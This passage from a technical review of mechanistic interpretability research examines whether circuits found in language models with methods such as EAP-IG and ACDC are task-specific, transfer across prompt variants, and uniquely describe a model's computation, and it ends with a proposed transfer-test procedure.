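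To measure specificity, they ablated each task's consensus circuit and recorded the damage to every task. If Δ(A, B) is the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B, then

specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

A gap near 0 means that removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task no more than removing another task's circuit. The experiments used two levels of detail, one with whole heads and MLPs as nodes and one with individual MLP neurons. They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

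| Nodes and scoring method | Median reuse at P = 50% | Average specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent across a task's prompts but barely specific to that task, so ablating them damages other tasks almost as much. Only a few neurons recur across a task's prompts, and they make up a small part of any prompt's circuit, but ablating them damages that task much more than others. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2 2B, circuits of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

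Circuits made of whole components overlap across tasks partly because EAP-IG selects mostly MLPs, and there are few MLPs to choose from. MLPs made up 93.5 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits in one of the two Gemma models and 98.5 per cent in the other. Gemma-2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so a circuit containing the top 10 per cent of these components has about 23 nodes. Any two 23-node circuits made up entirely of MLPs would share at least 20 of them.

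In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three attention heads sent most of its attention to the beginning of the text, which often means that a head is idle. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. The shared MLPs may do general work, such as retrieving knowledge or turning tokens into a useful representation.

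Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so this limits how far the objection applies to the 25 heads they found in both of their circuits. If general-purpose heads were as rare in GPT-2 medium as they appear to be in Llama, they could not explain most of that overlap. However, two tasks can share a head that not all six use, so we can't tell from the case study how many heads two unrelated tasks would share. The greater-than circuit, which Merullo and colleagues use as a contrast, is some evidence that the number can be small, though it comes from GPT-2 small and was found with different prompts and thresholds.

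The neuron results are harder to compare with the others than the table makes them look. The neuron circuits contain no attention heads, so the two levels differ in the kind of component as well as in detail. This may be why the indirect-object task was an exception. It depends heavily on attention, and ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The fact that neurons are more specific does not show that smaller parts of attention heads would be specific too, although the signals that Franco and colleagues traced make this plausible.

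A low specificity gap could also mean that both ablations damaged the model so badly that little accuracy was left to lose. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs, and for most tasks ablating the circuit did more harm. Their conclusions were the same with mean ablation instead of zeroing. These checks help, but neither would reveal a task-specific contribution if removing the shared MLPs was enough to ruin every task. When Li and Subramani ablated the shared and unshared parts separately, ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to the addition circuit eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition but 25 per cent on the other tasks, so whole components can be specific to a task, at least in this case.

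The scoring method affects which components a circuit includes even more than the task does. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23 for heads and MLPs, and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, which could reflect what EAP-IG tends to select as much as what the model reuses. Both methods found low specificity, so that finding doesn't depend on EAP-IG alone, but any claim about particular shared components should be confirmed by more than one method.

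### What would identify a reused motif

A reused motif should matter mainly for tasks that need its algorithm, while general machinery should matter for other tasks too. The most useful comparison is therefore between a pair of similar tasks and several controls, as in Zhang and colleagues' correlations of 0.72 and 0.48. The controls should match the pair in prompt length, answer format and difficulty. For the indirect-object task, a good control would also end by copying a name, but the right name would depend on something other than repetition, such as a stated preference. If duplicate-token heads matter only for the repetition task, while name movers matter for both, the two groups belong to different mechanisms even though they are in the same circuit.

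A head can be important in several tasks without doing the same job in each. To count as the same job, its attention should follow the same rule, its output should have the same kind of effect, and the same later heads should respond to it. In the indirect-object task, for instance, induction heads follow their usual attention rule, but later heads use their output as a pointer, so they are instances of the induction motif within a different mechanism. The division between a motif and general machinery is also not absolute. Induction is useful in so many texts that ablating induction heads may damage a wide range of tasks, yet these heads carry out a definite algorithm. An MLP that every task needs may carry out one too, but it can't be called a motif until someone has described what it does.

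The strongest test would be to use the description to predict how moving information from one input to another changes the model's answer. In Colored Objects, the induction and duplicate-token heads are supposed to indicate where the object was first mentioned. Suppose the question is about the pencil, which comes first in the list. One could patch in these heads' outputs from a prompt in which the pencil comes second. If the heads pass on a pointer, the model should become more likely to answer with the second colour. Patching in the heads' outputs from an indirect-object sentence would be a harder test, because the pointer would have to work across tasks. If this lowered accuracy without favouring the colour at the indicated position, the two tasks would share heads but probably not the signal those heads pass on.

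## Whether one circuit can describe a whole task

To find "the" circuit for a task such as indirect object identification or greater-than, researchers usually collect prompts for the task, score every edge on each prompt, average the scores, keep the highest-scoring edges and check that the result is faithful. Calling the result the model's mechanism for the task assumes that the model processes all the prompts alike, that averaging preserves the mechanism, and that a faithful circuit is the mechanism rather than one of several subgraphs that would pass the same check. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

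### Do all the prompts use the same computation?

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: indirect objects, addition, sequence completion and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists the object in each box, for example a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. The variants come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as the wording, the number of items, or the use of letters instead of names.

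For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5 per cent of edges, and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts. If f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) is the faithfulness of variant i's circuit on variant j's prompts, then

shortfall(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

They counted a transfer as failed when the shortfall exceeded what random variation in the test prompts could explain, typically about 0.06. Across GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the 136 pairs came out as follows:

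| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures was in Qwen2.5-7B on lists of eight items. On questions about the eighth item, the circuit found on those questions had a faithfulness of 0.93, but the circuit found on first-item questions had 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own questions, but its table gives 0.80.) The first-item circuit still scored 0.68 on questions about the seventh item, so most of the drop came between the seventh and eighth items. Perhaps the model finds the last item partly by how close it is to the question.

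In the other direction, the eighth-item circuit transferred to questions about the first item, so this is one of the 86 one-way pairs. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such pairs one mechanism includes the other, or the two partly overlap. Another possible explanation is that circuit discovery worked better on one of the variants. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on passive sentences ("John was given a drink by") scored only 0.52 on passive sentences, while a circuit found on active sentences scored 0.85 on them. A circuit that describes its own prompts this badly will probably fail on other prompts too, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both.

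A circuit that overshoots also counts as a success under the shortfall measure. In Qwen, the circuit for eight-item lists scored 1.98 on two-item lists, meaning that its gain over the corrupted run was about twice the model's. This counts as transfer, although the circuit's behaviour is far from the model's. In one of the seven pairs where neither direction transferred, the eighth-item circuit scored 0.96 on questions about the third item. This counted as a failure because the third-item circuit scored 1.08, even though 1.08 is further from the model's score of 1.

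Some of the remaining six pairs failed only narrowly, and the estimate of random variation does not include variation from rerunning the discovery. The clearest failure is the change from names to letters in the indirect-object task, where the circuits failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit, and the circuit for letters scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. The letter prompts end in "gave a drink to Person", after earlier mentions of "Person X" and "Person Y". An induction head could find both candidates by looking for what followed "Person", which is not possible with ordinary names. So a change that looks superficial to a reader may still give the model another way to do part of the task.

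### What averaging hides

If a dataset mixes two mechanisms, one might expect a single circuit to do badly on some of the prompts, so that the faithfulness check reveals the problem. Rai and colleagues tried this by mixing prompts from tasks that the model clearly handles differently. These are their results for two-number addition and two-item entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
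|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit fails on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit fails on addition, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28 per cent are in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. It is essentially the two circuits merged, which can't be seen from its faithfulness.

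All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43 per cent of the addition circuit and still matches its score. More than half of the addition circuit was therefore unnecessary for that score. Llama has roughly a million edges, and a circuit with 5 per cent of them is easily large enough to contain two mechanisms. A stricter size limit might have restricted the circuit to one.

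The mixture of prompts does not have to be even. GPT-2 small's circuit for sequence completion scores −0.47 on the indirect-object task. When indirect-object prompts made up 30 per cent of the data, the mixed circuit did 88 per cent as well on that task as a dedicated circuit, and at 40 per cent it did equally well. A rarer mechanism could still be missed, because edges are ranked by their average score. An edge that scores 1 on 5 per cent of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.05, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.1 on every prompt.

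Merging can happen, but does not always. With plain EAP instead of EAP-IG, seven of nine task pairs showed the same pattern. In one exception, the circuit from mixed addition and entity-binding prompts scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only addition. Patching every edge directly, which was done only on GPT-2 small, agreed with the main result.

Most discovery methods also add up an edge's scores over the token positions within a prompt. Haklay and colleagues found that opposite scores can then cancel, as described in the first section, and that the total can favour edges with small scores at many positions over edges with a large score at one. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of ten positions totals 5 and ranks above an edge that scores 4 at one position and 0 elsewhere. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, they compared ranking edges by total score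 with ranking them by their highest score at any position. The top 1 per cent of the two rankings differed in 17.5 per cent of their edges, compared with 3.6 per cent for the same ranking on different subsets of the data.

Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each edge separately at every position, as well as the connections that attention makes between positions. To score these connections, it replaces a head's query, key or value at one position with the corrupted version, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient with respect to it.

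To average these scores over prompts of different lengths, one has to know which positions correspond. Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. In prompts about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" would both be the subject, although they differ in length. The score of an edge e between spans is then

score(e) = (1/n) Σₓ Σ (scores in prompt x of all token-level edges that e covers)

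where n is the number of prompts. On the greater-than task, circuits found this way were about as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of the saving follows from the definition, because an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position or at none. Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as those written by people. But any schema reflects someone's idea of which parts of a prompt play the same role, and the indirect-object circuit has already shown that fixed positions can smuggle in the answer.

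### Grouping prompts before discovery

If averaging merges mechanisms, one can try to separate the prompts first. Rai and colleagues propose the following steps:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total absolute score, and record only which edges are in the set.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis.
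4. Group similar prompts with k-means clustering.
5. Average the scores within each group and extract one circuit per group, using an existing method.

The grouping worked very well on mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every group contained prompts from a single task. GPT-2 small's prompts fell into seven groups, four for indirect objects and three for sequence completion. Each group's circuit generally worked on its own task and scored near zero on the other, while circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both.

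Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, the method separated all the indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99 per cent of the entity-binding prompts by variant. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, and in a fifth they did so less clearly. Random grouping produced such a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Its automatic rule for choosing the number of groups typically produced ten where there were only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues supplied the right number.

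A clean split between groups does not show that their mechanisms differ, either. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, yet either variant's circuit scored 0.93 on two-number sums and 0.90 on three-number sums. Prompts that look different will often have somewhat different edge scores, and clustering detects this even if the computation is the same. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right, and the same caution applies to the clusters that Franco and colleagues found among prompt formats.

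### One computation, many faithful circuits

Even if all the prompts share a mechanism, there may be more than one faithful circuit. In the earlier toy model with two redundant heads, {A} and {B} are both minimal faithful circuits, and which one ACDC returns depends on the order of its tests. The intact model uses both heads, so neither circuit is the whole mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 how common this can be. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they trained small networks on Boolean functions and enumerated every possible explanation. They found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. In a second 2025 study, Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based edge scores, such as those from EAP-IG,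 vary greatly between inputs. A different sample of prompts may therefore give a different circuit even if the model's computation is the same.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* investigates this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is pure copying. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The study varies only how common the words are. It uses four frequency bands, each with 703 lowercase words of matched length, and a control condition that samples from all the bands according to natural frequency. The study ran ACDC three times independently for each combination of model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

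The circuits seemed to depend on word frequency. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gained over the core, own band | Accuracy gained over the core, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
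| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Circuits for rare words also tended to be larger. A researcher who extracted one circuit per band and compared the circuits' edges could easily have concluded that the model copies rare and common words differently.

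But extractions for the same band also differed a lot. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 per cent of a band's edges appeared in all three extractions, yet these circuits worked equally well on one another's test prompts. Rerunning the search for the same band would therefore produce most of the difference seen between the bands' circuits.

The edges that recur across conditions are more informative. The strictest core, made up of edges found in all five conditions, recovered 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. This drop is consistent with larger models containing more interchangeable edges, since each search would keep a different selection of them. In all models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the strictest core lacked. The strictest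 core was rich in the previous-token and induction heads of the standard copying mechanism. In Pythia-1.4b, it included all 25 heads that attended to the target as an induction head should.

The last two columns of the table show how much accuracy a band's remaining edges add to the core, first on prompts from that band and then on prompts from the others. The ratio of the second to the first, which the study calls transfer efficiency, ranges from 81 to 97 per cent. The study describes these remaining edges as the ones found in a single condition. However, the gain on a band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model, and elsewhere the study reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably include all of a band's edges outside the core, many of which other bands share. If so, the result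 shows that whole circuits transfer well but is weak evidence about edges unique to one band.

Circuits transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on common ones, while circuits for common words reached only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues might well have counted this as one-way transfer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. A replication on subject–verb agreement supports this explanation, since the rare-word circuits there were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Circuits still transferred well between bands, with an efficiency of 94 to 99 per cent.

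Another experiment copied the state of the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In every model above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 per cent of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band. This may not show that the model reaches the answer in the same way for all bands, because the effect peaked in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4b, where the state may already contain the answer, like the late neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example. In that case, the experiment would show only that the answer has the same format for all bands.

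### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether the procedure can find different mechanisms where they exist by applying it to models built to have two. The models were ten small four-layer transformers trained on a task in which the first token determines the rule. With one cue, the model has to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. With the other, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLPs in those layers impaired the memorised answers but not copying.

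In all six, the procedure detected the difference. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly across repeated extractions and had an overlap of 0.789. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Their accuracy on each other's prompts averaged 0.577, where guessing would give 0.5 because the test compares one rule's answer with the other's. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

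This control shows that the procedure can detect at least some differences between mechanisms. But it is an easy case, because one mechanism is mostly in attention heads and the other in MLPs. Two mechanisms that share most of their components would be harder to tell apart, and a large model could well contain such pairs.

The copying experiment could also miss small advantages on a circuit's own band. Depending on the model, an advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The experiment found a significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this advantage to resample ablation, because it vanished with zero ablation and was not significant with mean ablation.

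Neither check is conclusive. Under zero ablation, the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point in the three largest models, which is too small a gain to compare. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was larger, about 5 to 7 points, but too noisy to be significant. Slight specialisation by frequency therefore remains possible. The experiment also did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. The models do treat rare words differently in one respect, since intermediate predictions for these words settle on the answer in later layers.

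### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Whether a circuit counts as faithful depends on what the test leaves intact. Suppose the circuit includes the edge from head A to head D, but not A's edges to heads B and C. An edge-level test preserves what D receives from A and corrupts what B and C receive from A. A source-level test preserves what all three receive from A, because A is the source of at least one selected edge.

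In the copying experiment, source-level accuracy for the strict core was higher than edge-level accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 in Pythia-1.4b. The core of the largest model got only about 12 per cent of the prompts right at the edge level but almost all of them at the source level, because the source-level test restored most of the edges that the core was missing.

These figures come from a deliberately incomplete set of edges. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4b already averaged 88 per cent at the edge level, so a source-level test could add at most 12 points. A source-level test is most likely to mislead when the claim is, as here, that a small shared subgraph is sufficient for the whole task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that most circuit studies evaluate whole components or source nodes. A good score on such a test supports the choice of components, but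 showing that the edges drawn between them are the ones that matter requires another experiment, such as path patching.

### Merging and splitting

The two studies from 2026 reveal opposite errors. Extracting one circuit from a varied dataset may merge distinct mechanisms, while extracting a circuit for each condition and comparing the edges may split a single mechanism into several. Both errors can occur even when the circuits are faithful.

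| | Rai and colleagues | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Wording, number of items, position, kind of name | How common the words are |
| Discovery method | Mainly EAP-IG, always 5 per cent of edges | Mainly ACDC, with a threshold for each model |
| Circuits per condition | One | Three |
| Score | Faithfulness in logit difference | Accuracy |
| Error it exposes | Merging | Splitting |

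The results do not contradict each other. Changing the queried position or the number of items may change what the model has to compute, while using rarer words does not change the copying rule. The methods also differ, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks. When two edges are redundant, for example, ACDC keeps one of them, while EAP-IG may keep both or neither. At the same size as the ACDC circuits, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of the Pythia models above 160 million parameters. Larger EAP-IG circuits did better and also showed little advantage on their own band, at most 4.6 points.

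The studies agree where their tasks are most similar. Using different discovery methods, models and variations of copying, both found circuits with quite different edges that work on each other's prompts. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants, and no circuit fell more than about 0.02 short of the variant's own, although the overlap between circuits was as low as 0.40 in Llama. The circuits transferred even though some variants require matching a longer pattern. In "David Mary Hanna Sam Tom David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary Hanna Sam", the last name alone does not determine the answer, because both "Tom" and "Rachel" have followed "Sam".

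Edge overlap also predicted transfer poorly in other tasks. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48, while the two addition variants that transferred perfectly had an overlap of 0.36. Even circuits from two halves of the same dataset overlapped by only 0.58.

### The transfer test

Evaluating each circuit on the other conditions is more informative than comparing edges. Combining the precautions from both studies gives a procedure along these lines:

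1. Choose conditions that differ in one respect, and check that the model performs well in all of them. Set aside test prompts for each.
2. Extract at least three circuits per condition, each from a fresh sample of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Use the same method throughout, with a threshold chosen on a neutral mixture of the conditions.
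3. Run every circuit on the test prompts of every condition, keeping only its selected edges. Record how far each score is from 1 in either direction, so that overshooting does not pass for success.
4. On each condition's test prompts, compare the circuits from other conditions with the repeated circuits from that condition. If the repeated circuits score 0.90, 0.84 and 0.87, a circuit from elsewhere that scores 0.82 is weak evidence of a difference, while one that scores 0.40 is strong evidence.
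5. Repeat the comparison with the edges that appear in most of a condition's extractions, such as two out of three, and with random sets of edges of the same size.
6. Run the whole procedure on a pair of conditions that are known to use different mechanisms, and repeat the main comparison with a second discovery method and a second type of ablation.

Finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time on models that are small by current standards, so for larger models researchers may have to use gradient methods and accept less reliable circuits.

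| Result | Most likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit fails on new prompts from its own condition | Discovery did not work | Allow more edges or change the method before comparing anything |
| Circuits transfer in both directions | One circuit can serve both conditions, however little the edges overlap | Check whether both conditions contain the same mixture of mechanisms |
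| Circuits transfer in one direction | One circuit contains more of what both conditions need, or discovery worked better on one of them | Match the circuits in size and in faithfulness to their own condition, then test again |
| Circuits transfer in neither direction | The conditions probably rely on different mechanisms | Ablate the components specific to each circuit and check that this mainly damages its own condition |

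Addition shows why transfer in both directions calls for a further check. According to Rai and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues found that language models add numbers with a collection of separate heuristics rather than a single algorithm. Yet the circuits for different phrasings of a sum transferred to one another almost perfectly. The numbers came from similar ranges, so every dataset may have called for the same mixture of heuristics, and every circuit may have merged them in the same way. Checking this would require grouping the prompts by a property that separates the heuristics, such as the size of the numbers or whether the sum involves a carry, and running the transfer test on those groups.
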